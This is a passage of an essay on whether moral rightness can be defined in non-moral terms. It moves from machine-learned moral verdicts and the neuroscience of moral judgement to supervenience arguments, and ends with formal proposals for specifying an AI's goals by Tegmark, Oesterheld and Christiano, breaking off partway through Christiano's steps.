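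After training, a network's weights are fixed, and a mathematician could write the network as one very long formula. For the Moral Machine network, the formula would take 42 numbers that describe a dilemma and give the share of people expected to save one side. It is an exact function, since the same 42 numbers always give the same answer.

Someone could turn this into a definition by writing "Saving the left side is right if and only if the formula gives more than 50 percent". This definition would contain no moral word after "if and only if", and its length alone would not disqualify it. But the training gives us no reason to believe it, because the computer adjusted the weights to match people's choices. The formula therefore approximates which side most people would save.

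*A Word on Machine Ethics*, a 2021 reply to Delphi, argues that we can expect even a very good model of this kind only to mimic the population that supplied its data, giving roughly the answers we would get by polling them. This is slightly too strong. The Moral Machine network's prediction was more believable than the data about the 649 people, because it drew on many similar dilemmas. A fitted model can therefore remove errors peculiar to a few cases, but it will keep the errors that most people share.

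Another problem is that Delphi's input is a sentence rather than an act. Two descriptions of the same act may get different verdicts, although the act can't be both right and wrong. The sentence may also contain moral words. Someone who asks about "cheating a customer" has already made part of the judgment.

A network is also of little use to someone deciding what to do. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning. Nobody could use thousands of unlabelled weights as a premise, though someone could follow a network's output as she might follow an adviser who never gives reasons.

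### From verdicts to principles

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that facts about what people do or think cannot by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. We could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, but we would then have to defend it. Training only on the verdicts of unbiased people would not solve the problem, because ethicists are biased too, and we would need independent principles to decide whose verdicts to trust.

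One proposal is to take the principles from ethical theory and use machine learning only to establish the facts that the principles mention. This separates questions of principle from questions of fact, but it leaves open which principles are correct. Human verdicts on cases may still be evidence about that, though not proof.

A research programme called computational ethics tries to use verdicts in this way. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which researchers write moral principles as algorithms and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They were inspired by David Marr, who set out to describe vision as a series of computations.

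One of their examples is about allocating donated kidneys. A rule that may look reasonable at first, such as giving priority to patients in better general health, could put poorer patients at a disadvantage because they are more likely to have other illnesses. Once researchers discover this, they can change the rule and test it again.

Writing the rule as an algorithm makes such effects much easier to find, but it doesn't determine whether they are unjust or how much benefit to other patients would justify them.

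## Brain studies of moral judgement

A model can predict people's moral verdicts without reproducing how people reach them. To study that process, neuroscientists scan volunteers' brains while they judge moral cases, and give the same cases to patients with brain damage.

### Emotion and reasoning in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen-rich blood, which flows to the most active parts of the brain. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned nine people as they read roughly 60 dilemmas and judged each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". They then repeated the experiment with nine others.

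Some of the dilemmas, such as whether to take a bus or a train, weren't moral. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas included pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and throwing people out of a sinking lifeboat. "Impersonal" ones included turning the trolley away from five people and towards one, and keeping money found in a lost wallet.

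During personal dilemmas, people had more activity in several brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. Greene concluded that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of hitting a switch does not. He expected people who approved of pushing to take longer to answer, because they would have to overcome this reaction. In personal dilemmas, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate".

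In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and colleagues added 32 people to the nine from the second experiment. Personal dilemmas that people took a long time to answer involved more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes that people use for abstract reasoning and self-control. This area was also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer, for example that it was appropriate to kill one person to save several.

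In his explanation, the dual-process theory, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Fast emotional responses lead people to verdicts like "Don't push the man", which are easy to justify by appeal to rights and duties. Slower, conscious reasoning leads them to verdicts like "Save the five", which are easy to justify by the consequences. When the two processes conflict, a person's judgement depends on which one prevails.

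### Patients with brain damage

If emotion stops people from approving of the push, people with blunted emotions should approve of it more often. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area important for emotion that lies behind the lower middle of the forehead. The patients judged impersonal dilemmas much as other people did, but were more willing to approve of personal harm that would save more lives. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, other researchers have found the same in patients with frontal brain injuries and with a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

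Scans show only that a brain area is active while people judge, so these studies are better evidence that the area affects their verdicts. But it isn't clear that the patients judged differently because they felt less. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same patients reacted more strongly than other people in an experiment where one player proposed how to divide a sum of money, and neither player got anything if the other refused. The patients were more likely to refuse unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money.

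*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with this damage also tend to judge acts by their results and neglect intentions. So they may approve of the push because they overlook the intention behind it, which other people take into account. Damage to the hippocampus, an area needed for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of utilitarian options less often than other people and were more emotionally aroused during the task.

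Greene has since changed his account of the ventromedial area. According to *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014), he and Amitai Shenhav proposed that the area helps people combine different considerations into an overall judgment. Hu and Jiang suggest that it regulates emotion instead.

### Early findings that did not last

The difference in answering times was the first of Greene's results to fail. Berker (2009) explains in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that some of the personal "dilemmas" were not real dilemmas. One asked whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building to get rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers. When Greene and colleagues left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance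 of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a reply he described as work in progress, Greene accepted that the 2001 times did not support his theory.

He relied instead on a 2008 study in which people judged dilemmas while doing a distracting task. The task slowed utilitarian answers but not the others, as the theory predicts if only utilitarian answers need effortful reasoning. However, it didn't make utilitarian answers less common.

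The division into personal and impersonal dilemmas didn't last either. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas. Most of them thought that only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones set a utilitarian option against a deontological one (one based on duties or rights). Greene later called his original criteria "clearly wrong".

The areas that Greene found in 2001 have held up better than his interpretation of them. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 50 articles, 22 using dilemmas (713 participants) and 28 using simpler moral judgments, such as whether a described act was wrong (755 participants). Both kinds of task consistently involved areas in the middle of the frontal lobes, near the back of the brain's midline, and where the temporal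 and parietal lobes meet. Greene had found more activity in almost the same areas during personal dilemmas and had attributed it to emotion. But when Fu and colleagues compared their map with a database of other brain studies, it most resembled maps for thinking about what other people believe and intend.

Perhaps people think harder about the man on the footbridge as well as feeling more. The scans can't show whether they do, because most areas of the brain have several functions.

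Fu and colleagues did not find consistent activity during dilemmas in two areas that featured in the 2004 study, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which is involved in fear. This doesn't refute the dual-process theory, because most of the studies they combined compared moral dilemmas with other tasks, not utilitarian answers with deontological ones. Fu and colleagues also found somewhat more activity in a few areas for dilemmas than for simpler judgements. But they used a lenient statistical threshold, and no area was more active for dilemmas when they compared them only with simple judgements about bad behaviour.

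Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists now reject the dual-process theory on empirical grounds. The patient studies still make it likely that different processes contribute to moral verdicts and that brain damage can change the balance between them. It is much less certain that these processes divide neatly into emotion and reasoning.

### Different wrongs, different patterns

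In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Frederic Hopp and colleagues tested whether different kinds of wrong produce the same pattern in the brain. A single shared pattern might suggest that people are detecting a single property. They scanned 64 people who were judging short descriptions of wrongs such as cruelty, cheating and disloyalty. Compared with breaches of convention, every kind of wrong involved areas that people use to think about other minds. But each kind also had its own pattern, spread widely over the surface of the brain.

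This is some evidence that the brain has no single detector for wrongness, but it isn't evidence against a single definition of wrongness. People can recognise a triangle by sight or by touch, using different parts of the brain, even though "triangle" has an exact definition.

The brain may have no specifically moral part. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* concludes that people use the same general system to represent moral values and other values. Greene, in *The rise of moral cognition*, compares morality to vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than like a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they are for. If he is right, what unites moral judgments is what they do for people rather than which brain areas they involve.

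### Finding rules that people can't report

Experiments with pairs of cases have shown that people often can't state the rules behind their verdicts. Berker suggests how a brain scan might help identify these rules. Suppose the same brain area is active when people distinguish intentional from accidental acts in ordinary life and when they judge a certain group of moral dilemmas. Researchers could then check whether intentions explain the verdicts on those dilemmas. The patients who neglect intentions provide a similar clue.

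Such clues can be misleading, since a brain area may do one job in ordinary tasks and another in moral ones. Researchers would still have to test the suspected rule on pairs of cases. If it passed, that experiment would be the evidence for it, and the scan would only have saved time in the search. Berker compares the scan to a friend's tip about which theorem to try in a proof, since the tip may be very useful but isn't part of the proof.

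### Reasons to distrust some verdicts

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that we should trust some moral judgements less because of what we know about their origins. They are most suspicious of judgements like the one that pushing the man is wrong, which they think reflect ancient reactions to violence at close range.

Berker considers several ways to make this argument. One is that emotion produced these verdicts and emotion is unreliable, but many philosophers think that emotions help us notice what matters. Another is that the verdicts come from unreliable heuristics, but we would need to know the correct answers already to know that the heuristics are unreliable. A third is that evolution shaped the verdicts, but it presumably shaped our concern for saving more lives as well.

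He thinks the best version of the argument is this:

1. Deontological verdicts respond to whether harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So deontological verdicts respond to something that makes no moral difference, and we should not rely on them.

Berker objects that the argument depends mainly on its second premise, a moral claim that we could not have learned from a scan. The argument would be just as strong if emotion had nothing to do with the verdicts. He adds that a deontologist could argue in the same way that utilitarian verdicts ignore something that matters, such as the difference between one person's life and another's.

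Greene replied that facts can be essential to an argument that also has a moral premise. For example, research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that these decisions are unfair, we need both this finding and the premise that race ought not to matter.

He offered a similar argument about the footbridge. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues asked separate groups whether it was acceptable to sacrifice the man in one of four ways:

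| How the man falls | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch beside him | 59% |
| Someone drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch elsewhere | 63% |

Hardly anyone thinks it matters morally whether the killer uses his muscles or a switch, so Greene concluded that people's verdicts on such cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

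Greene is right about the juries, and his footbridge experiment is a real reason for doubt. But about 40 percent of people still disapproved when a switch dropped the man, so pushing can't be their whole objection. They may object to using him as a means of stopping the trolley, which many philosophers think is morally relevant. The figures also come from a questionnaire, not brain scans, and Greene agrees that his moral argument doesn't depend on scans, which he treats as one of several kinds of evidence for the dual-process theory. So Berker's main point about neuroscience still holds, although psychology can contribute more to moral arguments than he allowed.

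### Unfamiliar problems

Greene developed an argument that depends more on how people reach their verdicts in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, first published in 2014. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Automatic emotional responses tend to support deontological verdicts, and conscious reasoning tends to support consequentialist ones.
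2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience.
3. So when we lack enough experience of a kind of problem, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
4. A problem is probably unfamiliar in this sense if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts.
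5. So on such problems we should give less weight to deontological verdicts.

Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliable about problems that nothing had prepared us for. He thinks the trolley cases are unfamiliar in this sense. The medical researcher's choice between the man in front of her and many future patients would probably count as unfamiliar too, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about it.

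This partly answers Berker. The argument doesn't assume that any particular feature of an act is irrelevant, and it depends on the two kinds of verdict coming from different processes. Brain studies can therefore support it, but only by supporting its first premise, which many cognitive scientists now doubt. Königs (2018) reviewed Greene's revisions and still sided with Berker.

Even if the first premise is true, reasoning has to start somewhere. A person who concludes that she should sacrifice one life to save five starts from the thought that five deaths are worse than one. Someone else could reason just as carefully from the thought that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Greene suspects that philosophers who start from the second thought are mostly finding justifications for their automatic reactions. He may be right, but the utilitarian's starting point needs a defence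 too, and the advice to reason more doesn't settle which thought to start from.

It is also hard to know when experience has been adequate. A driver who brakes too late hits something and learns, but a person who makes a moral mistake may never find out, and her neighbours may praise her for it. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, which isn't obviously what is right. We would already need some way of recognising correct verdicts to tell whether trial and error has made our moral instincts reliable, even about familiar problems. The test of disagreement has a related weakness, since disagreement is a sign that somebody's instincts have gone wrong only if there is one correct answer for everyone.

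Lott rejects a simpler argument of Greene's about incest. It concerns a brother and sister who were separated in childhood, meet as adults, fall in love and take precautions against having children. Greene thinks we should not condemn them if our disgust evolved to prevent birth defects, which aren't an issue here, and we have no other reason to condemn them. Lott answers that the origin of the disgust makes no difference, because whether we should condemn the couple depends only on whether we have a good reason to.

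He may be right when people can give reasons. But philosophers who use reflective equilibrium often start from verdicts that they find obvious and can't support any further. If people would find a verdict obvious whether or not it was true, finding it obvious is poor evidence for it. Science can explain why people would find a verdict obvious even if it were false, and that would be a reason to give the verdict less weight, though not to accept its opposite.

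Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that even if the correct standard is utilitarian, the same research helps to justify relying on intuition rather than calculation in everyday life. Greene similarly recommends trusting automatic responses in ordinary personal dealings.

### From the process to the property

Greene and colleagues wrote in 2001 that their conclusion was "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They claimed to have explained some moral judgements, but not to have shown that any were correct.

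Even a complete explanation of why someone makes a judgement doesn't establish whether the judgement is correct. Suppose neuroscientists fully understood how people multiply. They could explain why one person multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 56, and why another, who is tired, gets 54, but they would need arithmetic to say which answer is correct. Similarly, people who once judged slavery permissible presumably used much the same mental faculties as those who judged it wrong, so a full account of those faculties would explain both judgements without showing which was correct.

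A naturalist who ties rightness to human psychology can reply that rightness may be more like colour than like arithmetic. If red things are the ones that look red to normal people in daylight, then someone who studies eyes and brains learns something about what makes things red. Yudkowsky's view is of this general kind, because he thinks "right" refers to a computation that human minds carry out. If he is correct, neuroscientists who discovered that computation would have discovered what "right" refers to.

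A naturalist would still have to separate the computation from its malfunctions. They might count a verdict as an error if the person would withdraw it on learning what had caused it. Some people withdrew their verdicts when they noticed that physical contact had influenced them. This test uses no moral words, and psychologists could carry it out. But a different test, such as what people would say after years of discussion, might give different results for the same brains.

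Patients with ventromedial damage are a difficult case for any such test. A deontologist will say that they have lost the ability to notice something important, and a utilitarian may say that they have lost a bias. Berker notes that many of these patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which is a reason not to treat them as moral experts. But they could be bad at running their lives and still be right about the footbridge. The naturalist could rule out their verdicts by counting only those of typical brains, but then a mistake that most people make would count as correct. If she counts only the verdicts of brains that work as they should, she has to explain what "should" means.

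## Definitions written in terms of physical states

One way to keep words like "should" out of a definition is to use only the vocabulary of physics. Words like "electron" and "mass" describe without evaluating, but with everyday words it is often unclear which they do. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, asks us to imagine that the law lets us describe a political candidate but not evaluate her. It would then be unclear whether we could call her honest.

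Frank Jackson has argued from supervenience that a definition of "right" in descriptive terms must exist, though it may be infinitely long. *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility* (Leuenberger 2018) reports that philosophers widely accept that moral and mental facts can't vary unless physical facts vary too. If they are right, Jackson's argument also works for a definition in terms of physics.

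### Jackson's list

Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, sets out the argument for "right" in the sense of "required", though it works equally well for "permissible". In physical terms, it goes as follows:

1. Take any possible act that is right. Describe the act and the whole world around it in physical terms, leaving nothing out. Call this description D₁.
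2. By supervenience, any other act that fits D₁ is right too.
3. Do the same for every other possible right act, to get D₂, D₃ and so on.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or".

The result is:

*An act is right if and only if it fits D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or ...*

Every right act fits the list, because the list includes a description of that act. Every act that fits the list is right, because otherwise it would be physically like a right act but morally different. So the list and the word "right" apply to exactly the same possible acts.

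This is a much larger version of the bare list in the ten-feature example, with an entry for every right act in every possible world. Brandom points out that if a particle can be at any point along a line, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers, so we couldn't number the entries 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Nobody could use the list to find out what is right, because we compile it by collecting right acts. If the medical researcher ought to treat the man in front of her, a description of her doing so is on the list. But we would have to know whether she ought to treat him before we could decide whether to include that description.

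The list also leaves open whether a shorter definition exists. Leuenberger gives the example of trying to say that a table has as many knives as forks on it, using only "knife", "fork", "is the same thing as" and basic logical words. We could write "There are no knives and no forks, or one of each, or two of each, or ...", but no finite sentence in this vocabulary will do. If we can also talk about pairing things off, one line is enough. Jackson's list might similarly be endless only because physics is an awkward vocabulary for a simple idea, or because right acts have no descriptive pattern, as believers in shapelessness think. According to *Naturalism and Normativity*, Jackson accepts that his conclusion is compatible with the absence of a pattern, and that people may need ethical language in practice.

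Jackson thinks that if two terms necessarily apply to the same things, they probably stand for the same property. He concludes that rightness is a descriptive property. He later called this reason "strong but not apodictic", or not conclusive. Stratton-Lake objects that we learn nothing about a thing from the fact that two labels for it match. When astronomers learned that Hesperus and Phosphorus were the same planet, they learned that there was one planet instead of two, but not what it was made of. Chemists learned what water is by studying it and finding what all samples of it share, which is how they came to match "water" with "H2O".

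This is a good objection to the idea that the list explains rightness. It also helps to explain how philosophers with very different views can accept supervenience. Butterfield (2011) notes in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* that G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare both accepted it, although Moore believed in moral properties distinct from all natural ones and Hare did not think moral words stood for such properties. Bart Streumer uses a version of Jackson's argument as a step towards concluding that nothing is right or wrong.

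### Whether the list exists

Philosophers use "supervenience" for several different claims, which support quite different arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*. Williamson (2001) objected in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* that the version Jackson relied on is too weak to support his conclusion, and that the versions strong enough to support it are more dubious.

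Jackson's comparisons of whole worlds can miss differences between acts within one world. Suppose a world's northern and southern halves are exact copies, and a woman in the north and her double in the south tell the same lie at the same moment. If we require only that duplicate worlds be morally alike, one lie could be right and the other wrong, as long as every duplicate of that world also contained one of each. Supervenience between acts rules this out, and since it is hard to believe that one lie could be right and the other wrong, this gap seems easy to close.

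Leuenberger objects that there may be no limit to how many things a possible world could contain. However large a number we name, finite or infinite, there could be a world with more things than that. There would then be too many descriptions to join into one definition. Even in logics that allow infinitely long sentences, we can join clauses only if they form a set, and in standard set theory some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. Leuenberger constructs a relation that supervenes on others but has no definition in terms of them, even an infinitely long one.

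He doesn't show that rightness is like this. He grants that the list would exist if rightness occurred only in worlds with our laws of nature and those laws limited the size of a world. A definition that covers only the acts human beings could actually perform probably doesn't need to account for the larger worlds.

### What Beth's theorem adds

In 1953, the logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that can sometimes guarantee a finite definition. It applies to first-order logic, in which every sentence is finite and "every" and "some" range over individual things, such as acts or particles, not over properties.

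The theorem completes Padoa's test for implicit definitions. Statements that fail the test, because they leave two ways of applying a word, don't imply any explicit definition of it. Beth proved that statements that pass the test do imply one. van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states it roughly as follows. Let T be a first-order theory that uses some physical words and the word "right". Call any arrangement of things that makes all of T true a model of T. Suppose that any two models with the same things in them, and the same physical facts, also agree about which things are right. Then there is a finite formula φ, containing only physical and logical words, such that T implies:

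*For every x, x is right if and only if φ(x).*

For example, suppose we already understand "pain" and "promise", and T consists of three statements:

- No act that causes pain is right.
- No act that breaks a promise is right.
- Every act that does neither is right.

Once we know which acts cause pain and which break promises, only one way of applying "right" makes all three statements true. T therefore implies that an act is right if and only if it causes no pain and breaks no promise, which is an explicit definition of "right". If we delete the statement about promises, acts that break a promise painlessly could be either right or not right, and T no longer implies a definition.

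To get a finite definition of "right" from Beth's theorem, we would need a first-order theory that connects "right" with physics and settles which acts are right in every one of its models. Supervenience doesn't provide one. An example of Humberstone (1998), in *Note on Supervenience and Definability*, shows why, if we apply it to three acts:

| | Painless | Keeps a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a joke | Yes | No |
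| Returning a book as agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Pulling a friend's tooth as agreed | No | Yes |

Suppose our theory is "Either the right acts are exactly the painless ones, or they are exactly the ones that keep a promise". Whichever half is true, two acts that are alike in both respects are both right or both not right, so supervenience holds among these acts. But the theory doesn't settle whether to tell the joke or pull the tooth, and it doesn't imply a definition of rightness. Utilitarians and their critics also accept supervenience, so we can't use it to determine which of them is correct.

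Humberstone's example compares acts within a single world. Comparing worlds doesn't guarantee a finite formula either, as Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson showed with an example from arithmetic that Butterfield describes. Mathematicians can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number. The numbers and the meanings of "plus" and "times" settle which sentences are true, and therefore which numbers are codes of true sentences. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly those numbers. Beth's theorem doesn't apply here, because first-order theories of arithmetic also have unintended models, with extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones. These theories don't settle which of the extra numbers count as codes of truths.

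Jackson's proposal to define moral words through mature folk morality might supply the missing theory. If people could write that morality down in first-order logic, and it allowed only one way to apply "right" given any set of physical facts, a slightly stronger version of Beth's theorem would guarantee a finite definition of "right" without any moral words. This would hold even if the theory also contained other moral words, like "just" and "kind". But a theory that strong would already settle every case, including the medical researcher's, so the theorem would only help us rewrite it as an explicit definition.

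The definition might also be extremely long, because the theorem sets no limit on its length. Butterfield remarks that if a definition can run to a billion pages, nobody can be sure that there isn't one. Centuries of failed attempts therefore don't prove that "right" has no finite definition. But van Benthem suggests that such a definition would do little to undermine the view that morality doesn't reduce to physics if human beings could never grasp it.

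### Tegmark's challenge

Some quantities in physics have short definitions, and one of them might turn out to be worth pursuing. The physicist Max Tegmark considers this possibility in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he asks what goal people could safely give a machine much more intelligent than they are. He explains that a completely well-defined goal for the whole future would specify where every particle should be at the end of time, but it isn't clear that time has an end.

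We could instead give every possible arrangement of particles a score for goodness. Tegmark thinks there are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of these arrangements. A table of the scores would resemble Jackson's list, but just writing out the number of rows would take more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most rows would describe universes without stars, planets or people, and Tegmark doubts that anyone could say how good those are.

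A formula would be shorter than a table. Tegmark lists several quantities that physicists can probably define exactly, but none of them is a plausible goal:

- Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. A closed system tends to increase it anyway, and without gravity the result is a uniform universe in which nothing changes.
- We could maximise the share of all matter that makes up human bodies, but this would favour packing the universe with people however miserable they were.
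- Computing capacity could increase even if there were nobody left to use it.
- The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a measure of consciousness. But ten billion people in unbearable pain might have more consciousness between them than nine billion happy people.

Tegmark thinks that what people care about is hard to define because of how they came to care about it. Our ancestors' brains couldn't work out which act would leave the most descendants, so they relied on rules of thumb, such as a liking for sweet food, which worked well at the time but often fail today. People now understand this, but they still don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They use contraceptives and drink diet soda because they care about what the rules of thumb make them want. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

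He is right about the quantities on his list, but they are too few to show that every physical formula would fail. An evolved response can have a fairly exact physical definition. For example, scientists can say quite precisely which mixtures of light look red to a typical person, but nobody would have found that definition by looking for simple quantities in physics. A physical definition of what people care about would probably have to include a great many facts about people.

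The example of contraceptives also shows that we could not learn from physics which of two standards to follow. A biologist could describe how many descendants an act will produce and how strongly it appeals to a person's rules of thumb. Someone who prefers the second standard isn't making a mistake about biology or physics.

### Oesterheld's formula

Caspar Oesterheld started with a moral theory and translated it into physical terms. He chose preference utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, taken together. Economists already had formulas for this, but they took the people and their preferences as given. A physical description of the world contains only matter, and doesn't come with a list of people. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, proceeds in six steps:

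1. **Build a world.** The world consists of cells, each in one of a limited number of states, and a rule that turns the state of the whole world at one moment into its state at the next. In the Game of Life, for example, the cells are squares on a grid that are either on or off, and what a square does next depends on its eight neighbours. The full sequence of moments is a history.
2. **Pick out structures.** A structure is any finite group of cells together with their states at one moment. A grid of only 10 by 10 squares has 2¹⁰⁰ groups of cells, which is more than 10³⁰. Oesterheld includes all of them, so he doesn't have to define "alive" or "conscious".
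3. **List the possible goals.** A utility function, u, gives every possible history a number. A higher number means that the history satisfies the goal better.
4. **Find how probable each goal is for each structure.** For a structure s, Bayes' theorem gives *P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)*. The prior, P(u), is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure, and simpler goals get higher priors. The likelihood, P(s | u), is how probable it is that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure.
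5. **Calculate the structure's welfare.** Multiply the number each utility function gives the history by the probability of that function, and add up the results.
6. **Add up the welfare** of every structure at every moment.

For a history h, the total is:

*Σ (moments) Σ (structures s) Σ (utility functions u) P(u | s) × u(h)*

The formula includes rocks as well as people. Oesterheld expects that for a structure like a rock, nearly all the probability will go to utility functions that give every history the same number, so the rock will make no difference to which history is best.

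Suppose only two goals could explain a certain structure. Light is the goal of having as many cells on as possible, and Stripes is the goal of having them on in alternate rows. In some programming language, Light takes three binary digits to write and Stripes takes five. If each digit halves the prior, the priors are 1/8 and 1/32. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.8, because the structure is much better at making stripes than at turning cells on.

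| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 1/3 |
| Stripes | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 2/3 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0375. Stripes starts out a quarter as plausible as Light, but it explains the structure eight times better, so it ends up twice as probable.

In the bright history, nearly every cell stays on, which is worth 12 by Light and 3 by Stripes. The striped history is worth 3 by Light and 12 by Stripes. The structure's welfare is 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 3 = 6 in the bright history and 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 12 = 9 in the striped one.

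The formula ranks histories, so a definition of "right" needs one more clause to apply that ranking to acts. An act could be called right, meaning permissible, if and only if no available alternative leads to a history with a higher total. But in Oesterheld's worlds each state has only one possible successor, so we would still have to define "available alternative."

### Choices the formula depends on

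Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are subjective. In a programming language where Stripes took seven digits instead of five, its prior would be 1/128. The probabilities would then be 2/3 for Light and 1/3 for Stripes, and the structure's welfare would be 9 in the bright history and 6 in the striped one. This would reverse the ranking of the two histories, even though every cell would be in the same state as before. The likelihoods also depend on what a rational being would choose, which decision theorists dispute.

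Adding up welfare requires a common scale. Suppose a second structure has a welfare of 5 in the bright history and 3 in the striped one:

| | Bright history | Striped history |
|---|---|---|
| Original structure | 6 | 9 |
| Second structure | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |
| Total if we double the second structure's numbers | 16 | 15 |

Doubling all of a structure's numbers doesn't change which histories it prefers or by what proportion, but here it changes which history is best overall. Oesterheld acknowledges that his formula makes this problem explicit but does not solve it.

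If the world never ends, the total may be infinite or never settle on a value. Oesterheld suggests checking whether the term-by-term differences between two histories add up to more than zero, a test much like overtaking. This often works, but sometimes the answer depends on the order in which we add them. Suppose the differences are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they add up to about 0.69, so the first history is better. If we take five negative terms after each positive one, the same numbers add up to about −0.11, so the second history is better.

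Nobody can calculate the total even for a small simulated world, because Ray Solomonoff's method, the usual way of giving simpler goals higher priors, is not computable. This makes the definition hard to test as well as hard to use. Oesterheld worries that vast numbers of trivial structures with trivial preferences might outweigh everything people care about, but this is difficult to check. He accepts that people may have to revise or discard his formula.

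Oesterheld chose preference utilitarianism before he wrote his formula. Someone who thinks a history is only as good as it is for whoever does worst in it could use the same cells, priors and welfare figures, but compare the lowest figures instead of the totals. The lowest is 5 in the bright history and 3 in the striped one, so she would prefer the bright history, while Oesterheld's formula favours the striped one. Her standard is defined in physical terms as exactly as his is.

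### How physics can rule definitions out

Physics can still show that some definitions fail. Tegmark imagines a machine that is built to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven and then discovers that there are no souls, so its goal is undefined. Physics can also cause a less obvious problem for Oesterheld's formula, which adds up welfare at each moment across the whole world. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Anyone who applied the formula to our universe would have to choose a way of dividing it into moments, or do without them.

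These constraints are meaningful only if we say in advance what counts as physical. Butterfield warns that claims about supervenience become trivial if people can keep adding properties to the physical side until it determines whatever they want. Someone could claim that physicists had overlooked a physical property that all and only right acts have. A definition of rightness in terms of that property would be short, but no more informative than Polemarchus's definition of justice.

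If definitions must be written in terms of particles and forces, we can discard those that refer to things that don't exist or that give two verdicts on one physical situation. Preference utilitarianism, the view that only the worst-off count, and many theories of rights could all pass this test, and physics gives us no reason to prefer one of them. But physics can also describe the people who have to choose, so another approach is to specify a particular human brain and define "right" by what that person would conclude after enough thought.

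## Definitions that point to a brain and its idealised reflection

We can define a number exactly without knowing which number it is. For example, there is exactly one correct count of the primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), but that bound has more than 10²⁹ digits, and nobody has any prospect of counting them. Mathematicians can still estimate the count, because they know how quickly primes become rarer as numbers get larger. About one in every 10³⁰ numbers below the bound is prime.

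*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay about how to give machines human values, uses this comparison to explain an indirect way of defining what is good. We describe exactly a person who thinks about ethics for a very long time, and define "good" or "right" as whatever she would conclude it is, without needing to know her conclusions first. Jackson's mature folk morality and Yudkowsky's unwritten computation are also indirect definitions, but neither man described the process exactly enough for a computer to carry it out.

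### Christiano's formalisation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted an exact goal for a very capable machine. The process he described in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) goes roughly like this:

1. Collect detailed data about one real person, including what reaches her brain and what her brain does in response.
2. Define her brain as the simplest program that would reproduce those data. The program turns sights and sounds into speech and movement, so it also gives responses to things she never saw or heard.
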